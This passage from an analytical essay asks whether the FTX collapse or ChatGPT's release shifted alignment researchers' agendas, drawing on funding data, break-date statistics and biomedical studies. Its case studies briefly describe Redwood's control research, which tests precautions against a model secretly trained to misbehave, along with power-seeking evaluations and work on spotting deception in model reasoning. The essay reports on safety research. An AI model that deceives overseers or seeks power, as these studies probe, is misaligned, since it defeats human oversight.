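Moreover, some apparent newcomers are established researchers who have started publishing elsewhere. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, found such a shift in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. NLP researchers increasingly publish at general machine learning conferences instead of their own field's. Jurgens attributed 58 percent of their gain in share at the general conferences to sending work on the same topics to different places, and the rest to changes in topic.

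The same may have happened in alignment. Someone who posted experiments on a forum in 2021 and submitted similar ones to a conference in 2024 would add to Silva and Oduro's count without having changed their research agenda. Alignment became more respectable after ChatGPT, which gave researchers more reason to submit to conferences, so some of the growth probably comes from researchers moving the same kind of work from forums to conferences. Including forum posts and preprints in the dataset would show how much.

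### Why a significant break need not mark a cause

The simplest test on a monthly series of agendas is to compare the average before November 2022 with the average after it and check whether chance could explain the difference. But a significant result at a chosen date is very weak evidence that the change happened then.

Jurgens's study mainly compares 2015–20 with 2021–26, and it finds that 4,181 established NLP authors raised the share of their papers at general machine learning conferences by 8.6 percentage points. To check that the result did not depend on splitting the data at 2020, Jurgens repeated the comparison with other split years, each time comparing the three years up to the split with the three years after it.

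| Split after | Years compared | Change in share at general conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2015–17 and 2018–20 | +1.7 points |
| 2018 | 2016–18 and 2019–21 | +1.6 points |
| 2019 | 2017–19 and 2020–22 | +2.4 points |
| 2020 | 2018–20 and 2021–23 | +3.6 points |
| 2021 | 2019–21 and 2022–24 | +6.3 points |
| 2022 | 2020–22 and 2023–25 | +9.0 points |

All six changes are statistically significant, so the migration Jurgens found is not an artefact of one cut-off. Someone who had run only the last comparison might have credited ChatGPT with all 9 points, but the first three comparisons are also significant and contain no papers from after 2022. The larger changes at later splits suggest that the movement sped up, although Jurgens selected authors separately for each row, so the rows do not follow a fixed group.

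A steady trend is enough to produce this pattern. If a share rises by 2 points every year, the average of any three years will be 6 points below the average of the next three. With enough data, the difference will be significant wherever the analyst splits the series, even though no split corresponds to an event.

Econometricians have a better method for when the date of a break is unknown. The analyst tests every candidate month, measures how much adding a break there improves the model's fit to the data, and keeps the month with the largest improvement. Testing many months makes a large improvement more likely to appear by chance, so the threshold for significance has to be higher. For a single shift in an average, the usual test statistic must exceed about 3.8 to be significant at the 5 percent level if the analyst chose the date beforehand, but it must reach nearly 9 if the analyst searched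 the middle 70 percent of the series. The model also has to allow for an existing trend, or the search will tend to find a break somewhere in the middle of any steady rise.

Even if the search picks out late 2022, it may not be able to distinguish 11 November from 30 November. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers publish 40 classifiable posts a month, half of them on prosaic work. About 25 posts then fall between the two dates, and only those posts can distinguish one break date from the other. The prosaic share of 25 posts has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so even a sudden jump of 10 points would be no larger than ordinary fluctuation. This also assumes that everyone responded immediately. If the change spread over six months, the estimated break would probably fall in the following winter or spring, after both events.

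The method is more useful for finding changes that began before either event. An analyst can run it on data that end in October 2022. A break that summer would suggest that researchers were already reacting to results such as Minerva's.

The number of safety papers may have grown even without a distinct break. It rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, or by about 68 percent a year. At that pace, there would have been about 270 papers in 2024 and 450 in 2025. The actual numbers were 580 and 1,282, so the earlier trend would explain a little under half of the 2024 count and about a third of the 2025 count. This estimate depends heavily on the 2020 count of 34, and the 2023 count may already include some response to ChatGPT.

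Extrapolating a topic's early growth is risky. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this by flagging 71 topics that, in the 2022 data, were new, growing fast, present at three or more conferences and still fairly small. By 2025, 19 of them had at least tripled their annual number of papers, compared with 11 of the 152 topics that were not flagged. Flagged topics were therefore more likely to triple, but most did not. Research on federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on many separate devices, was growing quickly in 2022 and then levelled off. If prosaic alignment would also have levelled off, an extrapolated trend understates the effect of the events of November 2022.

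### Categories from before the events

An analyst who invents categories in 2026 will tend to draw them around topics that later became important. Categories from before November 2022 avoid this bias. In June 2022, Kirchner and colleagues used a computer to group alignment writing by the similarity of the texts. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) lists the five resulting clusters as agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

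A study could keep these clusters fixed and assign every later document to the nearest one. It could use documents from July to October 2022 to measure how quickly the mix of clusters was drifting before FTX failed, then check whether the drift changed from November onwards.

The clusters do not match the division between prosaic alignment and agent foundations, although the alignment foundations cluster is close to agent foundations. They also don't fit subjects that barely existed in June 2022, such as ways of tricking public chatbots. An analyst should therefore report how far each new document lies from its nearest cluster. If the distances grow sharply in 2023, the field has moved into subjects that the old clusters can't describe, and the shares of the five clusters will be misleading.

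A study's answer can depend on how finely it divides the subject. Jurgens compared the earlier and later topics of researchers who had moved to general conferences with those of researchers who had not. Both groups appeared to have kept their topics when the papers were sorted by broad subject labels, one of which, "Artificial Intelligence", covered about 74 percent of them. With 50 narrower clusters, the researchers who had moved had changed topic noticeably more than the others. Five clusters may also be too few for alignment. A researcher who went from training models with human feedback to looking for deception in them would probably stay within one cluster.

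### Following the same authors month by month

The most informative study of dates would follow a fixed group of people through all their posts, preprints and applications from late 2021 to the end of 2023. The group could include, for example, anyone who wrote at least three pieces on alignment in the year to October 2022. Jurgens used a similar rule but then dropped authors who published nothing on NLP in the later period, which reduced the group from 5,403 to 4,181. That made sense for a study of where active researchers publish, but a study of alignment should keep people who stopped publishing, because they would include those who had to give up research when their grants ended.

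For researcher r in month m, the analysis would estimate

```
agenda(r, m) = usual level(r) + common change(m) + gap(m) × F(r) + other
```

F is again the researcher's exposure to FTX, from 0 to 1. The common change is how far researchers without FTX money had moved between October 2022 and month m. The gap is how much further a researcher funded entirely by FTX had moved. Both are zero in October 2022 by definition, and plotting them would show when each began to grow.

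| Result | Cause it would favour |
|---|---|
| Grantees leave theory as their own money runs out, while others carry on | Lost funding |
| Grantees and others leave theory at the same rate, starting in December or later | Evidence, or anything else that reached both groups |
| Both groups were already moving before November and do not speed up | The earlier trend |
| Only grantees move, and only from December | Interaction, or a slow reaction to lost funding |

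The first result would be the most convincing, because ChatGPT's release could hardly explain why grantees left in the order their money ran out. The analyst would need to know each person's payment dates and account for grantees who found another funder.

The start of the gap would be hard to detect. If the gap grew evenly to 12 points over six months, it would be 2 points after the first month, while the standard error in the earlier calculation, for a sample of 60 exposed and 120 unexposed researchers, was about 7 points. The data might eventually show that the two groups differed, but not whether they began to differ in November or in February.

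Gaps between publications add a further delay. If a researcher posts once every three months, her first post on a new topic will come, on average, about six weeks after she changes, which is more than twice the nineteen days between the two events. Records that people create every day would date the change better. The history of a shared draft or code repository can show the day someone stopped one project and started another, though only the researchers could release most of these histories. For a group as small as the FTX-funded theorists, a few dozen of them might be more informative than thousands of conference papers.

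## Cases in which only money or only evidence changed

Money and evidence both changed in the winter of 2022–23, so even precise dates for each researcher's change of agenda may not show which one caused it. At other times, one changed with less change in the other. The Future Fund began giving researchers money less than nine months before it collapsed, GPT-4 gave them more evidence in March 2023, and other donors eventually gave far more than FTX had. Each of these episodes has its own confounders. Biomedicine has cleaner cases, but its scientists work under very different conditions from a student on a summer grant.

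### The Future Fund's arrival

FTX's funding began almost as suddenly as it later ended. The other three large funders gave about $85 million to AI safety in 2022, so the Future Fund's $32 million raised the total by about 38 percent within half a year. If funding affects what researchers work on, some should have changed topic that spring and summer, when no funder had failed and ChatGPT did not exist.

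The evidence was changing too. In April, five weeks after the fund opened its call for proposals, Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that could explain jokes and solve multi-step arithmetic problems. Minerva, the model that beat the forecasts on competition mathematics in June, was a version of PaLM with further training on technical text. A theorist who took an FTX grant in May to experiment on language models might have been responding to the funding or to PaLM. The five-week gap is hardly more useful for separating these explanations than the nineteen days between FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release in November.

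Gaining and losing a grant can also affect researchers in different ways. The fund paid many people for projects they had proposed themselves, so a theorist with a grant for theory had no reason to change topic, but losing the grant forced her to choose again. The arrival of the money probably affected entry into the field more than choice of topic, because regrantors supported students and career-changers. An accurate estimate of the money's effect in spring 2022 could therefore be a poor guide to the effect of its loss that winter.

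Most of the fund's technical money went to prosaic work, so if agendas simply follow funding, the prosaic share should have risen when the fund arrived and fallen when it collapsed. ChatGPT's release would have raised the share. An analyst could look at people who first took up prosaic work on an FTX grant in spring 2022. If most of them were still doing it in late 2023 without the grant, their agendas did not simply follow the money. But ChatGPT may not be the reason they stayed, since by then they also had a year's experience of the work.

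### GPT-4 as a second evidence shock

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. The company reported that GPT-4 scored in around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind ChatGPT had scored in around the bottom tenth. Researchers learned a good deal that month about how fast the models were improving, but no major funder of alignment research failed.

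But funding was also changing. Grantees were still running out of FTX money and worrying about clawbacks, and Open Philanthropy had just raised its bar for grants. Soon afterwards, on 24 April, the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include GPT-4. A researcher who joined the taskforce may have moved for the job.

Even with funding held constant, a second release helps only if the analyst knows how it compares with the first. Suppose that researchers without FTX money moved 8 points towards prosaic work between November and February, and 5 points between March and June. Let t be the trend over four months, e the effect of ChatGPT, and k the effect of GPT-4 as a fraction of ChatGPT's. If everyone reacts within the period,

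```
November to February:  t + e      =  8
March to June:         t + k × e  =  5
```

These figures are invented, and so are the values of k below.

| GPT-4's effect relative to ChatGPT's (k) | ChatGPT's effect (e) | Trend (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 points | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 0.75 | 12 points | −4 points |

Nobody knows k, the size of GPT-4's effect relative to ChatGPT's. GPT-4 was the more capable model, but ChatGPT may have been the bigger surprise, and the answer depends heavily on whether capability or surprise mattered more. Slow reactions add to the uncertainty, because some of the change after GPT-4's release in March 2023 would be a late response to ChatGPT or to the FTX collapse.

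GPT-4's release may be more useful for studying how funding and evidence interact. By March 2023, some former FTX grantees had found other funding while others were still looking. If GPT-4 changed the research topics of those still looking more, that would suggest evidence has a stronger effect on researchers who have to choose a topic anyway. The November data can't isolate this effect. Because donors chose whom to fund, an analyst using the GPT-4 release would have to compare grantees whose agendas and prospects looked similar before FTX failed.

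### How much money came back

No single source covers funding for the whole period, and the definitions change partway through. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives figures for 2023 and 2024, mostly from funders' grant databases. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November 2026, gives figures for 2025 and expectations for 2026, many of them best guesses. Open Philanthropy now calls itself Coefficient Giving.

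| Year | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Long-Term Future Fund | Other funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46M | $30M | $4M | $10M |
| 2024 | $64M | $13M | $4M | $30M |
| 2025 | $324M | $35M (all causes) | $1M | $121M |
| 2026, expected | $1,000M (all catastrophic risks) | $64M (all causes) | $4M (successor fund) | $784M |

Total funding fell from about $117 million in 2022 to about $90 million in 2023, then recovered to $111 million in 2024. The recovery came from sources that the 2022 total did not include, such as the National Science Foundation and OpenAI, so funding from comparable sources probably recovered less than the total did. The three large funders that remained after FTX collapsed together gave about $85 million in 2022, $80 million in 2023 and $81 million in 2024.

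The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 may be too low. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $19.9 million in grants for all causes that year, of which $13.2 million went to AI safety, but Manifund cites the fund's own chart as showing $41 million. If the same two-thirds of that $41 million went to AI safety, the total for 2024 would be about $125 million, slightly above the 2022 level.

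Funding clearly grew in 2025, but by how much is uncertain. Coefficient's $324 million is the total for its transformative AI fund, which probably covers more than the category used for the earlier figures. Coefficient itself gives a higher figure, $351 million, for technical AI safety, security and field-building. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money at 86 percent. The 2026 row totals about $1.85 billion, but that includes funding for other catastrophic risks, some money counted twice because one funder gives through another, and money that donors have not yet spent.

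The totals are misleading for someone who had lived on a small FTX grant. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made many of its grants to individuals, gave $1.2 million in 2025, about a quarter of what it gave in 2022. In August 2026 it announced that it was closing. Large organisations did much better. FAR.AI, which received $625,000 from Open Philanthropy in December 2022, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

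### The reversal test

The return of funding suggests a test that doesn't depend on the nineteen days between FTX's bankruptcy filing and ChatGPT's release. If theorists left their subject because FTX stopped paying for it, some should go back when another donor offers to pay. New grants should make little difference if they left because ChatGPT persuaded them they were working on the wrong problem.

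In the invented field, if everyone who had moved for lack of money went back, the prosaic share would fall by 12 points under "mostly funding" and by 3 points under "mostly evidence". If only a quarter of them were willing to return, the share would fall by 3 points and less than 1 point, respectively. Over two years, a trend of 2 points a year would hide either fall.

Biomedical research shows that people may not return even when lost funding was the only reason they left. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied laboratories that depended on R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 lasts four or five years, and the head of the laboratory can then apply to renew it. The study included only grants that the NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018. In over 20 percent of cases, the new money arrived more than 30 days late.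 Tham and colleagues used tax records to compare staff in the laboratories where the money was late with staff whose funding had continued without a break.

In laboratories with a single R01, the funding gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of almost 40 percent. The difference appeared immediately and lasted at least five years. About half of these people seem to have left the country, and they were 90 percent less likely to publish in a given year. The money came back in every case, but the head of one laboratory told Tham and colleagues that a technician had taken another job by the time it arrived. An analyst running a reversal test on these laboratories would have found that restoring the money did not bring people back, and might have wrongly concluded that the gap had not caused them to leave.

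Changing topic a second time is also risky. Scientists who move far from their earlier work tend to have less success with the new work, which researchers call the pivot penalty. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds it even among applicants to PhD programmes, who have little reputation to lose. Having a referee who publishes in the target discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of the penalty at admission, though the evidence is only suggestive. Applicants who changed discipline and got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional research. A theorist who spent 2023 and 2024 testing language models would have new skills, colleagues and referees, which would make staying easier than going back.

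Donors' preferences complicate the test further, because the new donors had different priorities from FTX's. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for subjects such as interpretability and using weak models to supervise stronger ones. A fund backed by AI companies concentrated on finding dangerous behaviour in models, and the National Science Foundation's programme focused on the reliability of machine learning systems. Together these three sources supplied about $23 million in 2024, or a fifth of the total. A theorist could find nothing to apply for in those calls. By 2026 Jaan Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund included liability laws, speed limits on AI and off-switches, so some of the growth was going to policy. Several of the largest donors also look for projects themselves and take few or no unsolicited applications.

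A researcher considering a return to theory in 2025 had also seen two more years of progress in language models, so she might decline a grant that she would have accepted in January 2023. We could infer her views in 2025 from that refusal, but not her reason for leaving theory in the first place.

A visible return to theory would therefore be much stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose an analyst thinks such a return had a 20 percent chance of happening if lost money caused the original move, and a 5 percent chance if evidence did. Seeing the return would multiply the odds in favour of money by four, while seeing no return would multiply them by 80/95, or about 0.84, which barely changes them. The conference counts show neither an exodus from agent foundations nor a later surge, but they cover too little of theorists' writing to be conclusive.

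A better version would follow people whom a donor offered money specifically to work on their old subject. The Corrigibility Research Fund comes close. It pays for work on making AI systems accept correction, a problem theorists have studied for years, and plans to award at least $200,000 in 2026. Its first round drew more than 100 applicants, eight of whom received $132,000 in total, according to Manifund. A fairly small sum can evidently attract proposals on a neglected subject. If the fund's files show that many applicants had worked on similar problems before November 2022 and then left them, that would be some evidence that a lack of money had kept them away. But many may be newcomers, or people who described their language-model experiments in the fund's terms.

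### What it costs to move a scientist

Economists have measured more directly how far scientists will change direction for money. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined the NIH's requests for applications, which set aside money for a narrow subject such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers used an algorithm to compare the text of each request with each scientist's publications, then estimated from scientists' decisions to apply how much money made up for a given change in subject.

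Getting scientists to change direction was expensive. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), an essay about the research, Myers estimates that a scientist would want to expect roughly $4 million before making a 30 percent change in what they study. The requests typically offered $2–3 million in total. A working version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), expresses the result in standard deviations. It finds that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a fairly small difference in practice, takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

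Existing expertise mattered much more than the size of the budget. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity to a request affected the decision to apply about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners' publications moved towards the subject the NIH had asked for, but the shift faded after four to five years. This looks like a successful reversal test, with scientists drifting back towards their old interests as the grant's effect wore off. The staff in Tham and colleagues' study did not drift back, perhaps because they had lost their jobs, while Myers's scientists could return to an established line of work. It therefore matters a great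 deal whether FTX grantees stayed employed in alignment research through 2023.

Survey evidence also suggests small effects. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors at 150 large American research institutions what they would do with a hypothetical grant of randomly assigned size and length. The options included taking more risks, expanding current projects and pursuing projects less related to current work. Making the grant 15 to 30 percent larger or longer changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only 1 to 2 percentage points. Smaller grants made professors slightly more inclined to explore. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably has more influence on who applies than on what recipients do with it.

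Professors imagining a windfall are in a very different position from people who have lost their income. The survey mainly shows that secure researchers would not have rearranged their work because grants became somewhat smaller or shorter. If the same holds in alignment, the Future Fund's disappearance may have changed who entered the field more than what established researchers studied.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) describes a loss of funding that coincided with political suspicion. After relations between the United States and China worsened, American scientists who had collaborated with Chinese colleagues found it harder to get grants, and they tended to change topic. Those who stayed closer to their earlier topics lost more funding, and the effects were stronger in politically sensitive fields. Lost funding may have driven scientists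 to new topics, but some probably moved to escape suspicion, and moving may also have protected their grants. FTX grantees did not lose their funding because of their subject, so they had less reason to leave it.

### Growth without new funding

Scientific prizes are closer to the opposite case, in which researchers get a signal about a subject but little money to work on it. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2020) examined 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. It linked the winners to 11,539 topics and matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown in the same way over the previous ten years.

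The prizewinning topics began to grow faster than the matched topics the year after the award. After five years, they were 17 to 30 percent larger, depending on the measure. After ten years, they produced 40 percent more papers and attracted 37 percent more new scientists each year, and nearly half of the newcomers were publishing for the first time.

Jin and colleagues checked whether money explained the growth by looking at 2,853 topics with NIH funding. Before the prize, those topics had received no more NIH money than their matches, and the amount did not rise afterwards, but they still grew faster. So a topic can draw in researchers for years without a matching increase in its main public funding. Other donors may have given more, which the NIH data would not show.

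The study does not show that prizes cause growth, and Jin and colleagues describe the relationship as non-causal. A committee may choose a topic because its members can already see that it is about to take off, and matching topics on ten years of earlier growth would not reveal this. Topics also grew more when the prize came with money, so the study does not completely separate the signal from the funding. A prize is also only an approximate substitute for ChatGPT, because it mainly shows scientists that their colleagues value a subject, whereas ChatGPT also let them test a system themselves.

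COVID-19 looks like a better parallel, because it gave scientists an urgent new problem in early 2020. Many moved to it from distant fields, and research on the pivot penalty found that their papers tended to have less impact the further they had moved. But this finding measures how well the work did after the move, and does not separate the effect of the need for the research from the effect of the money on offer.

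Studies of the move to COVID-19 research don't separate the effect of money from that of the new problem either. Riccaboni and Verginer's *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research* (2021) used difference-in-differences to compare biomedical subjects by how closely they were related to the virus. Publications, grants and clinical trials all shifted towards COVID-19 together. *Global Trends in Highly Cited Studies in COVID-19 Research* gives the need for data and increased government funding as two possible reasons why countries with more cases did more research. The pandemic shows how fast scientists can change topic when a new problem and new money arrive together. In November 2022 a newly urgent problem arrived as money disappeared, so the speed of the pandemic response is an unreliable guide to how fast alignment research would change.

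### The likely size and speed of a response to the FTX loss

A rough calculation suggests that the direct loss of FTX grants changed the field's mix of agendas only modestly. In Tham and colleagues' study, gaps in NIH funding affected trainees most, making them 6 percentage points more likely to have no job in the US. If 60 of 300 technical alignment researchers lived mainly on FTX money, which is probably too many, about 4 of them would have left the field at the same rate. FTX's failure was permanent and the NIH gaps were temporary, so the true effect may have been larger. If it was five times as large, 18 would have left. If half the field was prosaic beforehand and all 18 were theorists, the prosaic share would have risen from 50 to 53 percent. If all 18 had switched to prosaic work instead of leaving, it would have risen to 56 percent.

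These assumptions are deliberately generous, at least for the grantees themselves, yet they give an effect well below the 12 points in the "mostly funding" example. The calculation leaves out newcomers who never got a grant and people without FTX money who faced higher bars at other funders. Including them could make the total effect of the collapse several times larger. The loss may also have been decisive for a particular grantee.

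The biomedical results also suggest when each effect should appear. Job losses began as soon as funding was interrupted, and Tham and colleagues found that gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. If lost funding mattered in alignment, departures should have clustered in the months when people's grants ran out, mostly in the first half of 2023. Growth after a prize, by contrast, started slowly and was still increasing ten years later, largely because new people arrived. A rise in prosaic work that continued through 2025 and depended on newcomers who had never held an FTX grant would be hard to attribute to the loss of FTX money.

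Alignment research differs from biomedicine in ways that could push the estimate either way. A professor who runs a laboratory has equipment, staff and decades of specialised knowledge, which is partly why Myers's estimate of the money needed to change a scientist's direction is so high. A theorist with a laptop and some programming experience could start testing language models within weeks. Laboratory staff who stayed in the American workforce after a funding gap earned 20 percent less than colleagues whose funding had continued, but an alignment researcher who joined an AI company might well have earned more than her grant had paid. So losing a grant may have led more researchers to change direction, and fewer to leave, in alignment than in biomedicine.

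Secondary funding protected some biomedical staff. Tham and colleagues found no effect on people in laboratories with more than one R01 grant, or on faculty. Many FTX grantees had neither a second grant nor a permanent post, and the few other donors who might have helped were becoming more selective at the same time.

The evidence effect may also have been larger in alignment than the prize results suggest. A prize for one branch of chemistry gives a chemist in another branch little reason to think her work will soon be useless. ChatGPT could have given an alignment theorist that reason, if it convinced her that companies would build powerful AI with current methods before her theory was ready.

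## What researchers say changed their agendas

Researchers were already worrying in print that theory would not be ready in time before ChatGPT's release. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022) described the field's main approaches and added their own opinions in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, published that August. Larsen was about 95 percent confident that deep learning, the method behind current language models, would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He gave the branch of theory he found most promising less than a 10 percent chance of connecting with deep learning in time. A theorist who gave the same reason for leaving in 2023 could be sincere even though ChatGPT might have had little to do with her decision. Her testimony would help only if she could also say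 when she formed that view.

### Two maps of the field

Larsen and Lifland last updated their overview on 9 October 2022, a month before FTX failed, so it shows the field before both the collapse and ChatGPT's release. It covers 24 approaches, and the researchers behind them had not endorsed the descriptions. Larsen wrote most of it while John Wentworth, one of the theorists it covers, was his mentor. Larsen and Lifland sorted twelve of the groups by whether they mostly thought about how to align powerful AI or mostly experimented with existing systems. Three were mostly conceptual, three were mixed and six were mostly applied, so by this count half the field's best-known groups were already learning from current systems.

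*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, from late November 2023, describes the field after both the FTX collapse and ChatGPT's release. Gavin Leech, one of its writers, included any agenda he had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on, and he expected the review to contain more than ten mistakes.

Most of the 2022 approaches reappear in the later overview. Work on testing what models can do had grown most visibly. In 2022 it was one project at ARC, which had three researchers in all. By November 2023 ARC's evaluations team had 13 people, and around 50 people worked on similar tests elsewhere. Researchers had also begun to steer models by editing their internal activity, and to study how structure forms inside a model during training. Redwood Research had dropped its project to train a model to avoid describing injuries. Encultured's plan to test AI systems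 in a multiplayer video game is missing from the overview's main list.

Some researchers were still working on theory. The 2023 review has 18 entries under that heading, but 12 have an estimated staff of five or fewer, whereas Leech estimated that about 1,000 people worked on prosaic alignment, most of them presumably at companies. Several of the small theoretical projects had found small donors. One on defining disempowerment had $60,300 through the funding platform Manifund, and one on predictions that influence their own outcomes had $33,200. An agenda can appear continuous on such a list even if the people working on it went months without pay.

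Leech recorded a "theory of change" for nearly every entry, an account of how the work might make AI safer. These accounts explain why an agenda might be worth pursuing, but not why anyone took it up in 2023 instead of 2021. The entries do not attribute any change to FTX's collapse or to ChatGPT.

Leech thought that the field's live agendas, apart from very broad subjects, had changed completely in the five years since he joined it. If that turnover was steady, about a fifth of the agendas would normally change in a year. This rate rests on his impression rather than a count, but it is a reason not to attribute every difference between the two overviews to November 2022.

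Some of the differences come from how agendas were listed or named, not from changes in the research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) first left out Steven Byrnes, who studies how human social instincts might inform AI design. He commented that he was still working on it, and the reviewers restored the entry. The same edition lists David Krueger's Cambridge laboratory in a "graveyard" of inactive efforts, although his group was still active at Mila, an institute in Montreal. It also renames prosaic alignment "iterative alignment", on the grounds that the people doing it would not choose the older name, so a program that compared the headings would record one agenda ending and another starting.

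The 2023 description of Ought's aims repeats Larsen and Lifland's wording from the year before, so it is weak evidence that Ought's staff still had those aims.

### Six cases

The cases below vary in how much they depended on FTX and how closely they worked with current models.

| Case | Known FTX link | Work in August 2022 | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | $1.25 million grant, set aside | Theory, and tests of language models | Both continued and testing grew (2023) |
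| Ought | $5 million approved by a regrantor | The research assistant Elicit | Elicit, in a new company (2023) |
| Redwood Research | None named in the overviews | Adversarial training and interpretability | Mainly control (2023) |
| Conjecture | Bankman-Fried was an early investor | Interpretability and automated research | Imitating human reasoning (2023) |
| MIRI | None named in the overviews | Mathematical theory of agency | Policy (2024) |
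| John Wentworth | None named in the overviews | Theory of abstraction | Theory of abstraction (2023) |

The two organisations with the clearest FTX grants show little sign of changing topic. In 2022, ARC's theorists were trying to train one model to report what another represents as true, even when people can't check the answer, and they were still working on that problem a year later. Beth Barnes's tests of whether language models could successfully seek power were also under way before FTX failed, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 may well have helped that work grow later. ARC was also a poor test of how losing income affects research, because it had other supporters to fill its funding gap.

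Ought had more to lose, and during 2023 most of its staff moved to a new company built around Elicit, a change the 2023 review describes as a pivot or spin-off with unclear details. Losing a funder could explain turning a charity's product into a business, but so could the sudden demand for language-model tools after ChatGPT's release. Elicit, a research assistant, existed before either event, and neither explanation involves a change of research problem. A survey that recorded only changes of employer would still count these staff as movers.

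Redwood's change of topic was larger. In 2022 it was trying to make a language model extremely reliable by searching for inputs that made the model fail and training the model on them. By late 2023 it was working on control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. To test a set of precautions, Redwood proposed secretly replacing the model with one trained to misbehave, then checking whether the precautions caught it before a simulated catastrophe. The review names Open Philanthropy as Redwood's funder, so losing an FTX grant does not obviously explain the change.

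ChatGPT is not an obvious cause either, because Redwood was already experimenting on language models. Doubts about its earlier method also predate both ChatGPT's release and the FTX collapse. In August 2022, Larsen worried that adversarial training might only push the misbehaviour somewhere else in the model. That was an outsider's opinion, but disappointing results are a common reason to change methods, and a study would miss this reason if it let researchers choose only between funding and ChatGPT as explanations.

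Conjecture had less to learn from ChatGPT than most, because in 2022 it already acted as though AGI would arrive within five to ten years, and some of its staff expected it in two to four. Its main work was interpretability and using language models to speed up alignment research. By late 2023 it wanted to build limited systems that partly imitate human reasoning, which it hoped would make a ban on unlimited ones easier to pass. Leech classified this plan as theory, whereas Larsen and Lifland had called Conjecture mostly applied. The two classifications aren't equivalent, so the difference doesn't prove that Conjecture moved towards theory, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who reacted to better language models moved away from it. As with Anthropic, Bankman-Fried's investment in Conjecture is only a minor complication.

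MIRI is the one organisation in the table that gave up most of its theoretical work. The 2024 edition calls it a policy organisation and lists its agent foundations work in the graveyard, noting that some of the researchers continued elsewhere. When MIRI announced its new priorities in January 2024, it said it had changed them because alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and governments needed to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

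Pessimism about research doesn't fully explain why MIRI turned to policy in 2024 and not in 2022. According to Larsen and Lifland, MIRI already thought in August 2022 that the field was very far from a solution, but it had even less hope for policy. Something must also have improved its opinion of policy, and the public's reaction to ChatGPT is a good candidate. Leech called 2023 the "Year of Governance and Advocacy" and noted that Barack Obama was more or less talking about alignment. If this is right, MIRI was responding more to how politicians and voters had reacted than to what ChatGPT could do.

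Wentworth continued his 2022 research into whether very different minds end up using the same abstractions, such as "tree" or "person". If they do, it would be easier to tell an AI what people care about. About two people were still working on this a year later. Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical theory Larsen gave less than a 10 percent chance, also continued. Researchers who stay are as informative as those who leave. If Kosoy had read the same arguments as a theorist who left, the arguments alone can't have been enough to make someone leave, and an interviewer should ask what else differed. The difference may have been money, since Kosoy's agenda had several funders by late 2023.

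Tamera Lanham joined Anthropic without changing her research topic. In summer 2022 she was exploring how to make a language model reason in readable English, so that an overseer could check its reasoning for deception. By November 2023 she was pursuing the same idea at Anthropic. Researchers who already studied current models were much more likely than theorists to find an employer that wanted their existing agenda.

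None of these cases clearly shows a researcher abandoning theory because FTX stopped paying. This is weak evidence that it seldom happened, because both overviews describe organisations and named agendas, and would miss a student who lost a small grant in December 2022 and took a programming job.

### How far to trust a stated reason

Testimony is most useful for facts that only the researcher knows. She can tell an interviewer that she had drafted a job application in October 2022, or that she considered three topics and rejected two because no one would pay for them. If a donor offered to replace her FTX grant in January 2023 and she refused, lack of funding did not force her to leave. But ChatGPT may not have persuaded her either, because she may have wanted a higher salary or distrusted the donor.

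Reasons are harder to report accurately than events. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. They gave plausible reasons, such as the quality of the fabric, but none mentioned position. When asked about it, almost all denied that it could have mattered. People think far more about changing careers than about choosing stockings, but they also have more time to construct a good explanation afterwards.

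Alignment researchers who changed agendas have a reason to cite new evidence, such as ChatGPT's release, rather than lost funding. Their colleagues admire people who change their minds when the facts change, while needing the money sounds like a lapse of commitment, especially from someone who now works at a company building the systems she used to worry about. Organisations also have a reason to be selective about the explanations they give, since donors and potential recruits read their announcements. Some people may have the opposite bias, and a researcher who regrets leaving theory might prefer to blame FTX.

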